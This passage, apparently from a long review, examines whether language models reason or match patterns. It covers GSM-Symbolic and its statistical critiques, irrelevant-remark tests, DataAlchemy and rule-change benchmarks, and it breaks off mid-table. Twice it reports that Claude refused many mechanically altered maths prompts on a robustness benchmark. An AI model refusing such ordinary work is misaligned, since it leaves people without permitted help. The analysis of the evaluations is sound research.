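For most of the open models, the second part was about half of the total, which can happen even when a model's results on most questions don't change between versions. Suppose a model always gets 90 of 100 questions right and gets the other ten right in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 95%, and the second part is 0.1 · 0.25 = 0.025 out of a total of 0.95 · 0.05 = 0.0475, or 53%. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, so the second part includes any randomness in the answers.

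The benefit of reasoning is less clear. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning, the average drop from typos, missing words and extra spaces shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 school maths problems from 90% to 70%, even with written reasoning. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 mechanical changes to the text of competition maths problems. Frontier models mostly handled these changes, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Open reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

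These results show that the strongest models of 2025 and 2026 depend much less on option order and layout than small models do, but typos can still lower their scores. A drop caused by typos is not by itself evidence of a shortcut, because a typo may make a word harder to recognise without pointing towards any particular answer. In the radiator example, by contrast, the model's answer followed the position of the option, which is a wrong rule that we can state and test.

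### Whether one shifted test predicts another

Researchers often draw general conclusions about a model from a single shifted test. Boglioni and colleagues examined whether a model that does well on one such test also does well on others. Simply comparing the scores would be misleading, because a model that is better at the task overall tends to do better on every test. They therefore worked, as described earlier, with what remains of a score after subtracting the part that familiar accuracy predicts. For a shifted test d at point t in training, this remainder is:

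e_d(t) = s_d(t) − f_d(s_familiar(t))

Here, s is accuracy and f_d is a curve fitted to the scores on test d. The partial correlation between two tests is the correlation between their remainders. Suppose a model's accuracy on familiar data predicts scores of 60% on HANS and 55% on another test, but the model scores 63% and 52%. The remainders are +3 and −3 percentage points. If the two remainders usually have opposite signs, the partial correlation is negative, even if both scores rise during training.

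The models were four sizes of OPT, which Meta released in 2022, and three sizes of OLMo2. They ranged from 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. The partial correlations followed no consistent pattern and were no stronger in larger models.

The accuracies also differ greatly from test to test. These are the averages for the largest model of each family after fine-tuning on 128 examples from SNLI, on tests where guessing gives 50%:

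| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MultiNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail, from science exam questions | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT 30B scored 86.0% on MultiNLI but 49.7% on PAWS. The sentence pairs in PAWS have very similar wording whether or not they mean the same, so a model that relied on word overlap would do badly. OPT did better than OLMo2 on SciTail but worse on PAWS.

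The lack of a pattern in the partial correlations is weaker evidence than these scores. Neighbouring points in a training run are similar, so two sets of residuals can correlate positively or negatively by chance, and there were only three runs per model. Boglioni and colleagues also could not tell whether the test sets were in the models' pretraining data, and they studied only inference tasks. But nothing in their data supports the assumption that a model that succeeds on one shifted test will succeed on another.

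A result on a single test therefore supports a claim about the shift in that test, and a wider claim needs tests with different cues. If the wider claim is about a training method rather than one trained model, it also needs several training runs, as the 100 versions of BERT show. The score on each test should be reported separately. OPT 30B was tested on MultiNLI and PAWS, and it did well on one and no better than guessing on the other, but its average of 68% would suggest a moderately reliable model.

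## Rewritten maths problems and the dispute over GSM-Symbolic

A model that has learned how to solve a school maths problem should still solve it when the names and numbers change. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 language models this way and concluded that the models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Its best-known result is that accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points when one irrelevant remark was added to a problem. Other researchers have since disputed the paper's statistics, its choice of numbers and the irrelevant remarks it used.

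### How the test works

The problems come from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school maths problems that require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from its test set and turned each into a template, with blanks for names and numbers. In one template, somebody has x building blocks, y stuffed animals and z stacking rings, and then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total number of toys to t. The question is how many balls were in the tube:

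balls = t − (x + y + z)

In the original problem this is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. A program filled in each template in 50 ways, giving 50 tests of 100 questions each. Every prompt began with eight worked examples and included an instruction to think step by step.

Other versions change the number of clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. An extra clause lowers the price to 30 cents a minute after 25 minutes, and the answer becomes $24. A second clause adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, and the answer becomes $18.

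The last version, GSM-NoOp, adds a remark that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini both subtracted five and answered 185.

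| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

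The 65-point drop was for Phi-3-mini, a small model that scored 83.7% on the full GSM8K test and 18.0% with the remarks. The strongest model, o1-preview, lost about 19 points.

### The argument for pattern matching

Mirzadeh and colleagues define reasoning as the use of logical steps to reach a new goal, which excludes repeating a memorised solution. Their case that the models do not reason can be set out as follows:

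1. Someone who understands a problem can solve it whatever the names and numbers. The models' scores varied between the 50 tests, and most were lower than on the original problems.
2. Each extra clause adds a similar amount of reasoning, but scores fell faster with each one.
3. Someone who understands a problem ignores a remark that has no effect on the answer. The models turned such remarks into calculations.
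4. All this is what one would expect if the models match each question to similar ones in their training data, where problems seldom contain unnecessary information.
5. The models therefore probably match patterns instead of reasoning formally.

To support their point about irrelevant remarks, the researchers also changed the worked examples in the prompt. In one experiment, all eight examples were variants of the test question without the remark, so they showed exactly which steps to take. Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 hardly improved, although some weaker models did much better. In another experiment, each of the eight examples contained an irrelevant remark and a solution that ignored it. This did not help Llama 3 8B or Phi-3 either.

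The conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, so it depends on whether something other than pattern matching could have produced the same scores. Other possible explanations include chance, larger numbers, harder questions and remarks that a sensible reader might think relevant.

### Whether the scores changed by more than chance

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post on the ICLR conference blog, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov first examined how much a model's score should vary between tests. If a model averages 75% on tests of 100 unrelated questions, its scores should have a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B averaged 74.6%, with a standard deviation of only 2.9 points. The variation that Mirzadeh and colleagues found striking was smaller than chance would produce with unrelated questions, because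 all 50 tests used the same templates, some of which a model nearly always gets right or wrong.

Chance also produces more variation as accuracy falls towards 50%, so the growing variation with extra clauses is not evidence that pattern matching has become harder. But chance may not explain all of the growth. For Phi-3-mini, chance alone would raise the standard deviation from 3.9 to 4.8 points when one clause is added, but the measured figure rose from 2.9 to 5.6.

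In the revised paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that an ideal reasoner should not be modelled as a series of coin tosses. A pupil who can solve every primary-school problem and no secondary-school problem would score exactly 50% every time on a test with ten of each. Similarly, a model that solves a problem should solve it again when only the names change, since renaming makes the arithmetic no harder. Gemma 2 9B did not always do so. This is a fair objection to calling the model perfectly reliable, but a model with a sound method and occasional slips would behave in the same way. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people slip too, but think this would be very rare on such easy sums.

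Ivanova and colleagues then tested whether each model's score on the rewritten problems differed from its score on the originals. Only four of the 25 models differed significantly at the 5% level. Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and Phi-2 did worse on the rewritten problems, and Llama 3 8B did better. With only 100 original problems, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the test could easily miss a real drop of five points.

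Two of the four significant results may come from mistakes in the original table. It lists the same score (74.6%) and standard deviation on the rewritten problems for Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version, although the two scored 61% and 74% on the originals. The entries for the two versions of Gemma 7B match in the same way. In a later re-run, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 55.0% on the originals to 47.4% on the rewritten problems instead of rising, and Gemma 7B's stayed at about 48%.

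Testing the models together gives somewhat more support for a decline. Related models tend to make similar errors, so Ivanova and colleagues chose one model from each of seven groups and tested whether their scores tended to fall. With the largest model from each group, the p-value was 0.047, meaning that a difference at least this consistent would occur about 5% of the time if rewriting had no effect. With the smallest models, it was 0.078. The researchers call this weak evidence of a decline and add that a decline would not show that the models cannot reason.

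### Harder numbers

The rewritten problems may also have been harder. In the toy template, the program chose the total from between 100 and 500 and the number of bouncy balls from between 85 and 200. The original problem had a total of 62 and 14 bouncy balls, both below these ranges, so the template could not have produced it.

Ivanova and colleagues estimated the effect by measuring how often two models made mistakes in plain addition as the numbers got longer, then applying those error rates to the three calculations in the toy problem. By this estimate, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. The 4.5-point gap is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points on the whole test. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the estimated gap was 0.8 points. These estimates come from a single template, and a model may add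 more or less reliably inside a word problem than in a bare sum.

Mirzadeh and colleagues answer that they kept the numbers within a range that models handle well. They extracted the equations from Gemma 2 9B's written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the rewritten problems. If a problem takes three calculations, this difference would lower the score by less than two points, but the model lost 7.9. When the problems had two extra clauses, 97.1% of the equations were still correct. At that rate, the model would complete even ten calculations without error about 75% of the time, but it solved only 41.8% of these problems. Arithmetic errors therefore cannot explain its difficulty with extra clauses, and it must often have chosen the wrong calculations.

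### A mixed model for related questions

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the 25 models again, leaving out OpenAI's four and one version of Phi-3. They had the result for every question, so they could take into account that 50 variants of one problem are not 50 unrelated questions. For each language model, they fitted this equation:

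log-odds of a right answer = a + b · R + u

R is 1 for a rewritten problem and 0 for an original. The term u represents how easy each template is for the language model. Statisticians call this a mixed model because it combines a fixed effect, b, with effects that vary at random between templates. The odds ratio, eᵇ, is below 1 if rewriting makes a right answer less likely.

For Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, the odds ratio was 0.23. If Phi-2 solves a template 60% of the time in its original form, its odds of success are 1.5. Multiplying these by 0.23 gives odds of 0.345, or a 26% chance of success. The average score fell less, from 60.0% to 39.7%, because Phi-2 nearly always solves or nearly always fails many of the templates, and on these the same odds ratio changes the probability only a little.

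To measure the uncertainty, the researchers drew templates at random, with repetition, and refitted the equation 2,000 times. The change was significant for eight of the 20 models, and all eight did worse. After a correction for having tested 20 models, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

The other 19 may still have been affected. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models. If rewriting made no difference, only about one in 20 tests should be significant by chance. But all the models answered the same 100 original problems, so anything that made those versions easier would have helped many models at once.

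One such advantage was smaller numbers. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in a question by adding up their base-10 logarithms:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

γ is 5.1 for the original toy problem, which uses the numbers 31, 8, 9 and 62, and 7.8 for a variant that uses 60, 70, 50 and 300. Across the whole test, the rewritten problems contained significantly larger numbers than the originals. When the researchers added γ to their equation, the effect of rewriting was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

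Larger numbers explain only part of the effect even for these four. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio moved substantially towards 1, from 0.33 to 0.59, but Gemma 2B's moved only from 0.42 to 0.49. That small change was enough to make Gemma 2B's result no longer statistically significant.

The effect remained significant for Phi-2, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, a model trained for mathematics. Długosz and colleagues tried to find the reasons by changing the format of the worked examples:

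- **Phi-2** probably has trouble with arithmetic. When it wrote a short program and a computer ran it, its score barely depended on whether the problem was an original (66.0%) or rewritten (63.8%). The measure γ may have missed this because it ignores fractions and the difficulty of particular operations.
- **Llama 3 8B** had trouble with unfamiliar formats. With two new layouts in ordinary language, its score on the original problems fell from 55% to 21% and 16%, and it often gave no answer at all.
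- **Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral** did significantly worse on rewritten problems only with the standard worked examples. Larger numbers did not have a significant effect on them in that format. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except that the two models repeat patterns from their training data, but they could not rule out a strong sensitivity to the format of the prompt.

The original explanation is still the most plausible for the remaining two models. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and Długosz and colleagues did not test the irrelevant remarks.

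### Whether the remarks are irrelevant

The drop on GSM-NoOp is too large to be chance. Ivanova and colleagues found it significant for all 25 models. Their joint test gave a p-value of 0.016, the lowest possible with seven models. They considered the drop the most interesting result in the paper and suggested telling models that some of the information might be irrelevant.

Another objection is that some of the remarks may change the question. In one published example, ten loaves cost $9 each and ten muffins $3 each, and the problem asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves and 2 muffins". The official answer is $60, and o1-preview and o1-mini were marked wrong for answering $39, the difference for the food that remained. A person could easily read the question that way, because there seems to be no other reason to mention the donation. In other examples the mistake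 is clear. One problem gives today's prices, adds that they were 10% lower last year and asks what somebody should pay now, but o1-preview took 10% off.

Mirzadeh and colleagues never released the GSM-NoOp problems, so nobody else can count how many are ambiguous. In March 2026, a re-run added new remarks, written by Claude Opus 4.6, to 945 of the rewritten problems. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse with the remarks, as models had in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the remarks (12%) to be truly irrelevant. On the problems with those 117 remarks, the three models scored only 0 to 2 points lower than without any remark, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

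The GPT-4o result is especially informative because the re-run used the version that was current when Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote their paper. If that version did badly on the full set but not on the filtered one, the difference must come from the remarks, not from two years of progress in AI.

With 117 questions and a score of about 95%, the margin of error is roughly four points, so the result rules out a drop of 30 points but not one of three. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the remarks and accepted 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5 did. Agreement between the two judges was weak, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Any drop in the models' scores was within the range expected by chance on both judges' selections, so the result does not depend on which judge was right.

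A more serious problem is that both judges were language models. If such models tend to treat any nearby number as relevant, a judge will reject the remarks that mislead the models under test, and the drop will disappear even though nobody has shown that the rejected remarks were ambiguous. Some rejections do look too strict. The filter removed a remark that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, because either price might apply, though most people would probably use the current one. It accepted a remark that four of the boys in a group were siblings of some of the girls, which is unlikely to tempt anybody to use the number in a calculation.

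Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, had a person choose the remarks. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three for each template, and the person picked one that did not affect the answer but was plausible enough to distract. The researchers also wrote two neutral controls of the same length, one containing the same number as the remark and one without a number. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models wrote out their reasoning:

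| Added text | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text without a number | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Neutral text with the same number | −5.2 | −7.6 | −2.1 |
| Distracting remark | −17.1 | −30.3 | −15.6 |

Extra length had almost no effect, and an extra number explains less than a third of each drop. The remark's apparent meaning for the problem matters most. A shortcut like "use every number in the question" would therefore not fit these results, because it would cause equally large drops with neutral text.

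The two selections have opposite biases. The judges in the re-run kept remarks that nobody would use to solve the problem, while the person working with Qu and Gomes looked for remarks that somebody might use. For remarks that are clearly irrelevant but still tempting, the true effect probably lies between the two results. Asking people to solve the same problems would help to settle the question. If people also subtract the donated loaves, the answer key is wrong. If they ignore last year's prices and the model does not, the model has misunderstood the problem.

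### Where the calculation goes wrong

Qu and Gomes also looked inside the models for the source of the errors. They describe four stages in solving a word problem. The model first reduces the story to quantities and their relations, then chooses the operations, fills in the numbers and calculates the result.

To find the stage at which a distracting remark causes an error, they took problems that Llama 3.3 70B solved with neutral text but not with such a remark. They copied the internal state for the neutral version into the model as it processed the distracting one. Copying at any of the first 22 of the 80 layers made the right answer about as probable as in the neutral version. By layer 36, copying had almost no effect, so the remark had already caused the error. Other experiments had shown that the model chooses its operations between these layers.

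The researchers then doubled the output of the 134 attention heads in those layers that counteracted the misleading remark. This corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% when they doubled the output of randomly chosen heads. Switching off 297 heads in the same layers reduced accuracy from 100% to 2% on problems that the model normally solved, while switching off 297 heads elsewhere reduced it only to 98%.

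This evidence weakens the argument that wrong answers show a lack of reasoning. The model seems to have a general procedure for word problems, and the remark disrupts one part of it. But the experiments do not show whether the remark was ambiguous, because a model that left out the donated loaves on a reasonable reading of the problem would also select different operations in those layers.

### Other rewritten tests

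GSM-Symbolic is one of many tests that alter published maths problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) lists others that use larger numbers, insert irrelevant sentences or change the order of the premises. Two further tests distinguish between explanations that GSM-Symbolic does not separate.

GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, is a private set of new problems meant to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. A model that scores lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K has therefore probably gained from contamination. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior*, such tests link part of the drop to memorisation. This supports one suggestion by Mirzadeh and colleagues, that contamination might have raised scores on the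 original problems. A score inflated by memorisation is weak evidence of how well a model reasons on new problems.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) alters difficult competition problems in two ways. A simple change leaves the solution method intact, while a hard change keeps most of the wording but makes the original method fail. As an invented example, suppose a problem asks for the smallest value of x² − 6x + 11. Completing the square gives (x − 3)² + 2, so the answer is 2. Changing 11 to 15 is a simple change, and the same method gives 6. Requiring x to be a multiple of 4 is a hard change, because x can no longer be 3. The smallest value is now 3, at x = 4, but a model that repeats the familiar method will still answer 2.

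Such a test detects a memorised method better than changing names and numbers does, because a model using that method would give a particular wrong answer. But a lower score on the hard changes does not by itself show memorisation, since these changes also make the problems more complex, as Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) note in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*.

A more recent approach classifies single problems instead of whole models. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) starts with problems that a model always solves and rewrites them in up to seven ways, including new names, a distracting remark, typos and a contradiction that leaves the problem without a solution. If a₀ is the accuracy on the original and a_φ the accuracy on rewrites of type φ, the largest drop is:

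Δ = max over φ of (a₀ − a_φ)

A success counts as "robust" if Δ is at most 0.10 and as "spurious" if it is at least 0.25. This meets the requirement of Mirzadeh and colleagues for consistency on each problem, but the label "spurious" is too strong, since the largest of seven noisy drops will often be large by chance. For example, if a model has a 90% chance of solving any version of a problem and makes eight attempts at each of the seven types, the chance that at least one type will show a drop of 0.25 or more from a perfect original score is about three in four.

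### Newer models

The strongest models of early 2026 handled most of these changes well. On the scrambled competition problems of *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while Claude Opus 4.6, which refused many of the prompts, lost 52%. Three of the 13 changes added irrelevant information by mixing in the text of a second problem, but the prompt stated which problem to solve, so the task was unambiguous.

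Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, altered partly worked solutions and asked models to continue them. Removing steps or adding unnecessary ones changed the accuracy of GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash by no more than one point. Extra steps lowered the accuracy of the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini by four points. Neither study repeats GSM-NoOp, since one scrambles the text and the other alters the solution. The re-run with Claude Opus 4.6 is still the best evidence on how a strong 2026 model handles irrelevant remarks in otherwise ordinary problems.

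### Which premises stand

New names and numbers lowered accuracy for many of the small open models of 2023 and 2024, but usually by a few points, and partly because the new numbers were larger. GPT-4o's score changed by only 0.1 points. The variation between tests was not evidence against reasoning, because chance would produce at least as much.

Extra clauses lowered most models' scores, and the small models' scores fell too steeply for arithmetic mistakes to explain. But the clauses also made the problems harder, and a model can reason correctly about easy problems and still fail on harder ones. In 2024, o1-preview already scored about as well with two extra clauses as without them.

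The premise that irrelevant remarks lower accuracy has the strongest support. The 2024 models did much worse on problems with such remarks, and Llama 3.3 70B still lost 17 points when a person had selected the remarks. Some of these losses come from real errors, such as subtracting the small kiwis. Others may come from reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, but nobody can tell how many without the original problems. There is no good evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5 does much worse when the remark is clearly irrelevant.

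The conclusion that language models do not reason doesn't follow from these premises, even for the models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested. Pattern matching is still a plausible explanation for the drops in score of a few small models, such as Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, for which nobody has offered another explanation. The other models' scores could equally come from a general method that sometimes fails when the numbers are large, the problem is long or a remark suggests the wrong operation.

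## Tests with new rules, new combinations and unfamiliar tasks

A maths problem with new names and numbers can still be solved by the same method as the original. Other tests require a method that the model has not practised, because they combine known steps in a new way, change a rule of a familiar task, or require programs in a language with very little published code. Such tests have led to opposite conclusions. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues argued that step-by-step reasoning in language models is a "mirage", but a year later AI systems settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades.

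### Letter transformations in DataAlchemy

Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch in their artificial environment, DataAlchemy, so that they could control exactly what was new to the models. Each problem is a short string of letters followed by labels for the steps to perform. F1 is a rotation, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. F2 is a position shift, which moves the first letter to the end. The model must write the string after the first step and then the answer.

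For APPLE with F1 and then F2, the solution is:

1. The rotation turns A into N, each P into C, L into Y and E into R. The result is NCCYR.
2. The shift moves the N to the end. The answer is CCYRN.

A solution counted as correct only if every part of it was right:

| Test | Example of training data | Example of test | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar combination | F1 F2 | F1 F2 | 100% |
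| New combination of known steps | F1 F2, F2 F1 and F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 0.01% |
| One step absent from training | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% |
| Both steps absent from training | F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 0% |

The models made systematic errors on new combinations. They always got the first step right but almost always gave a wrong answer. When asked to apply F1 twice, they applied F1 and then F2, as they had in training.

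The few correct answers were coincidences. For the string ANAN, the rotation and the shift both give NANA, so a model that performs the wrong one still gets the right answer. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%. A model that always performed the wrong second step would therefore score 0.01% after rounding, which is the score Zhao and colleagues report.

Models trained only on F1 followed by F2 got every answer right when tested on F2 followed by F1, but got every intermediate string wrong. The order of these two steps doesn't affect the answer, so a model that ignored the labels and always rotated first would get the same scores. Zhao and colleagues then paired the shift with a step that reverses the string, for which the order does matter, and accuracy on the swapped order fell to 0%.

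Models trained on four-letter strings also failed every problem with two, three, five or six letters. Given IGLLQ, one model wrote the four letters TYYV instead of the correct answer, TYYDV. Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is a sophisticated form of pattern matching that fails even under moderate distribution shifts.

### What a learner could have inferred

No learner, human or model, could have passed the tests with unseen steps, because the training examples lacked the necessary information. If F2 never occurs in training, nothing indicates that it stands for a shift rather than, for example, reversing the string. The scores of 0% on these tests are therefore not evidence about reasoning ability.

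The new combination is a fairer test, because the training examples show what each step does. But those examples also fit a simpler rule, "after F1, perform F2", because F2 always came second when F1 came first in the three training combinations. The errors show that the models learned this rule instead of "perform the step that the label names", so this is a real generalisation failure and a clear case of a shortcut.

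The design made the model unusually likely to learn the shortcut. With two steps there are only four combinations, and leaving one out removes all the evidence against the shortcut. With ten steps there would be 100 combinations, and training on 99 of them would show each step in many different contexts. Li and Webb's small models were more likely to learn the intended rule when their training data had more variety of this kind. Even in the experiments with string reversal, Zhao and colleagues used only two steps at a time.

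They also found that a 0.00015 share of the unseen examples was enough for the models to adapt quickly and recover their performance. If that is a share of all four-letter strings, it amounts to about 70 examples. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly enlarges the range of familiar data. But a model that learns from 70 strings and then handles hundreds of thousands of others has learned a step it can apply to any string, or learned to apply a known step in a new place, rather than memorised the examples.

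Recovery was weaker when the letters themselves appeared in unfamiliar arrangements. Extra training helped if the added strings were close to the test strings, but had little effect once the two differed by three edits. In another experiment, models trained on the letters A to M had to shift the positions of the letters in NNNQ, and one wrote AACE instead of NNQN. This shift works the same way for every letter, so the training data contained the rule the model needed.

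### From narrow training to large models

Small model size alone does not explain the failures. Goedecke, in a critical blog post, describes the method as training a model of about 600,000 parameters, but Zhao and colleagues report similar results for models of up to 3 billion. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the letter problems. Both scored 100% on familiar combinations, but on new ones Llama scored 8.52% and Qwen scored 0.01%.

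A stronger objection is that the training was narrow. The fine-tuning used 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about three million examples of a single task. That is enough to teach a large model the same shortcut, whatever it knew before. The results therefore show a risk of fine-tuning a model on examples that leave out some combinations.

The results from Zhao and colleagues are much weaker evidence about a general chatbot that receives instructions in words. If a prompt explains that F1 means "rotate each letter by 13 places", the model has all the information it needs to apply F1 twice. Zhao and colleagues did not test this case. Their results show that step-by-step solutions can rely on a shortcut, but not that they usually do, and the total variation bound cannot show that either.

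### Combining steps after reinforcement learning

The models in DataAlchemy learned by reproducing worked solutions token by token. Reinforcement learning can instead reward only the final result. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that this improved performance on several tests of new combinations, especially complex ones.

The closest counterpart to DataAlchemy is *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a 2026 paper by Yuan and colleagues. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), they showed that reinforcement learning can teach models to apply one string-transforming function to the output of another.

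*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to problems with checkable answers. It joins two problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. For example, a model might first have to work out how many people are in a group, and then what that many tickets cost. After training on such pairs, the models had to solve chains of three:

| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
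|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The models handled longer chains than they had trained on, whereas Zhao and colleagues' models failed when the number of steps changed. But part of the gain may come from solving each problem more reliably. If errors are independent, the smallest model's accuracy on three-problem chains implies that it solved 74% of individual problems before the training and 89% after. Scores on ordinary tests also rose, which suggests that the training did more than teach the models to join problems.

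A longer chain is also different from a new structure. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separate the two with the number game Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The numbers 7, 5, 3 and 2, for instance, allow expressions of different shapes:

- (7 − 5) · (3 + 2) = 10 splits the work evenly between two brackets.
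- 7 − [5 − (3 − 2)] = 3 nests one bracket inside another on the right.

Reinforcement learning improved results on games with more numbers than in training and on expression shapes that the models had never practised. The models mastered evenly split expressions first. Expressions nested on the right remained fragile even at the same nesting depth, possibly because a model writing from left to right must choose the first number before it has worked out the bracket.

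These results show that language models can combine learned steps in new ways, though success depends on the training and the kind of combination. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* therefore treats longer chains, switching between skills and relying on much earlier steps as separate difficulties.

### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Another way to make a method new is to change a convention. In ordinary base 10, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, which has no digit 9, the sum is 100:

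1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine. Write 0 and carry 1.
2. In the left-hand column, 2 + 6 + 1 again makes nine. Write 0 and carry 1.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues made this approach well known in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on eleven tasks, each in a standard and an altered version. The altered versions included arithmetic in other bases, Python with lists counted from 1 instead of 0, and chess with the starting positions of two kinds of piece swapped. The models usually did better than chance on the altered versions but much worse than on the standard ones. Separate questions checked whether the models had understood the changed rule.

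The prompt states the new convention, so a model that answers 89 in base 9 was given the information it needed. That answer suggests that the model used ordinary base-10 addition. Other errors are harder to interpret. Most people who know how to carry would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, because they have had little practice. A lower score can therefore mean either that the model applies a general method less reliably or that its method works only in base 10.

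Later tests show that models can still fail to follow rules that a prompt states in full. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, gave DeepSeek V3, an open model released in 2024, a map of a 64-cell grid and asked it to plan a route between two rooms. Only 16% of the plans stayed on the grid and avoided the walls, and none of those reached the goal.

Kumar and Cohen then identified the first illegal move in each failed plan on 60 practice problems and added a correction for each to the prompt, such as "from this cell you can only go north or south". On new problems, 89% of plans were valid and reached the goal. Adding complete solutions to similar problems took ten times as much text and raised success to only 9%. The model could evidently plan a route but did not apply the map consistently. Some of the corrections may also have revealed walls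 that the model would encounter again.

Newer models do well even in games whose rules they have to work out for themselves. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model scored 99% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of this kind. By Chollet's standard, the more the developers had prepared the model for such games, the less this score shows about generalisation.

### Rare programming languages

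*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) takes its unfamiliar tasks from programming languages that people invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight single-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. For example, `[->+<]` adds the number in one cell to the next by moving it across one unit at a time. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, and a Shakespeare program reads like a play. Unlambda builds everything out of functions.

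The benchmark has 80 problems in four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program must pass all six of its tests. The prompt includes the language's documentation, so the models do not have to know the language already. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript.

In the rare programming languages, five strong models scored between 0% and 11.2%, and none solved a problem above the easiest level. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, well within what chance could produce. GPT-5.4 had the best result, solving nine Befunge-98 problems when it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the error messages. *EsoLang-Bench* concluded in an earlier version of its abstract that high scores on standard coding tests increasingly reflect memorisation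 instead of reasoning.

Within months, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, reported much higher scores on four of the five languages. They tested models as agents that could edit files and run programs without limit. They left out the fifth language, Unlambda, because its programs ran too slowly. The table compares GPT-5.4's scores in the two studies and adds those of Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, 684,596 public GitHub projects are labelled "Python".

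| Language | Labelled GitHub projects | GPT-5.4, best score without tools | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 80.0% |
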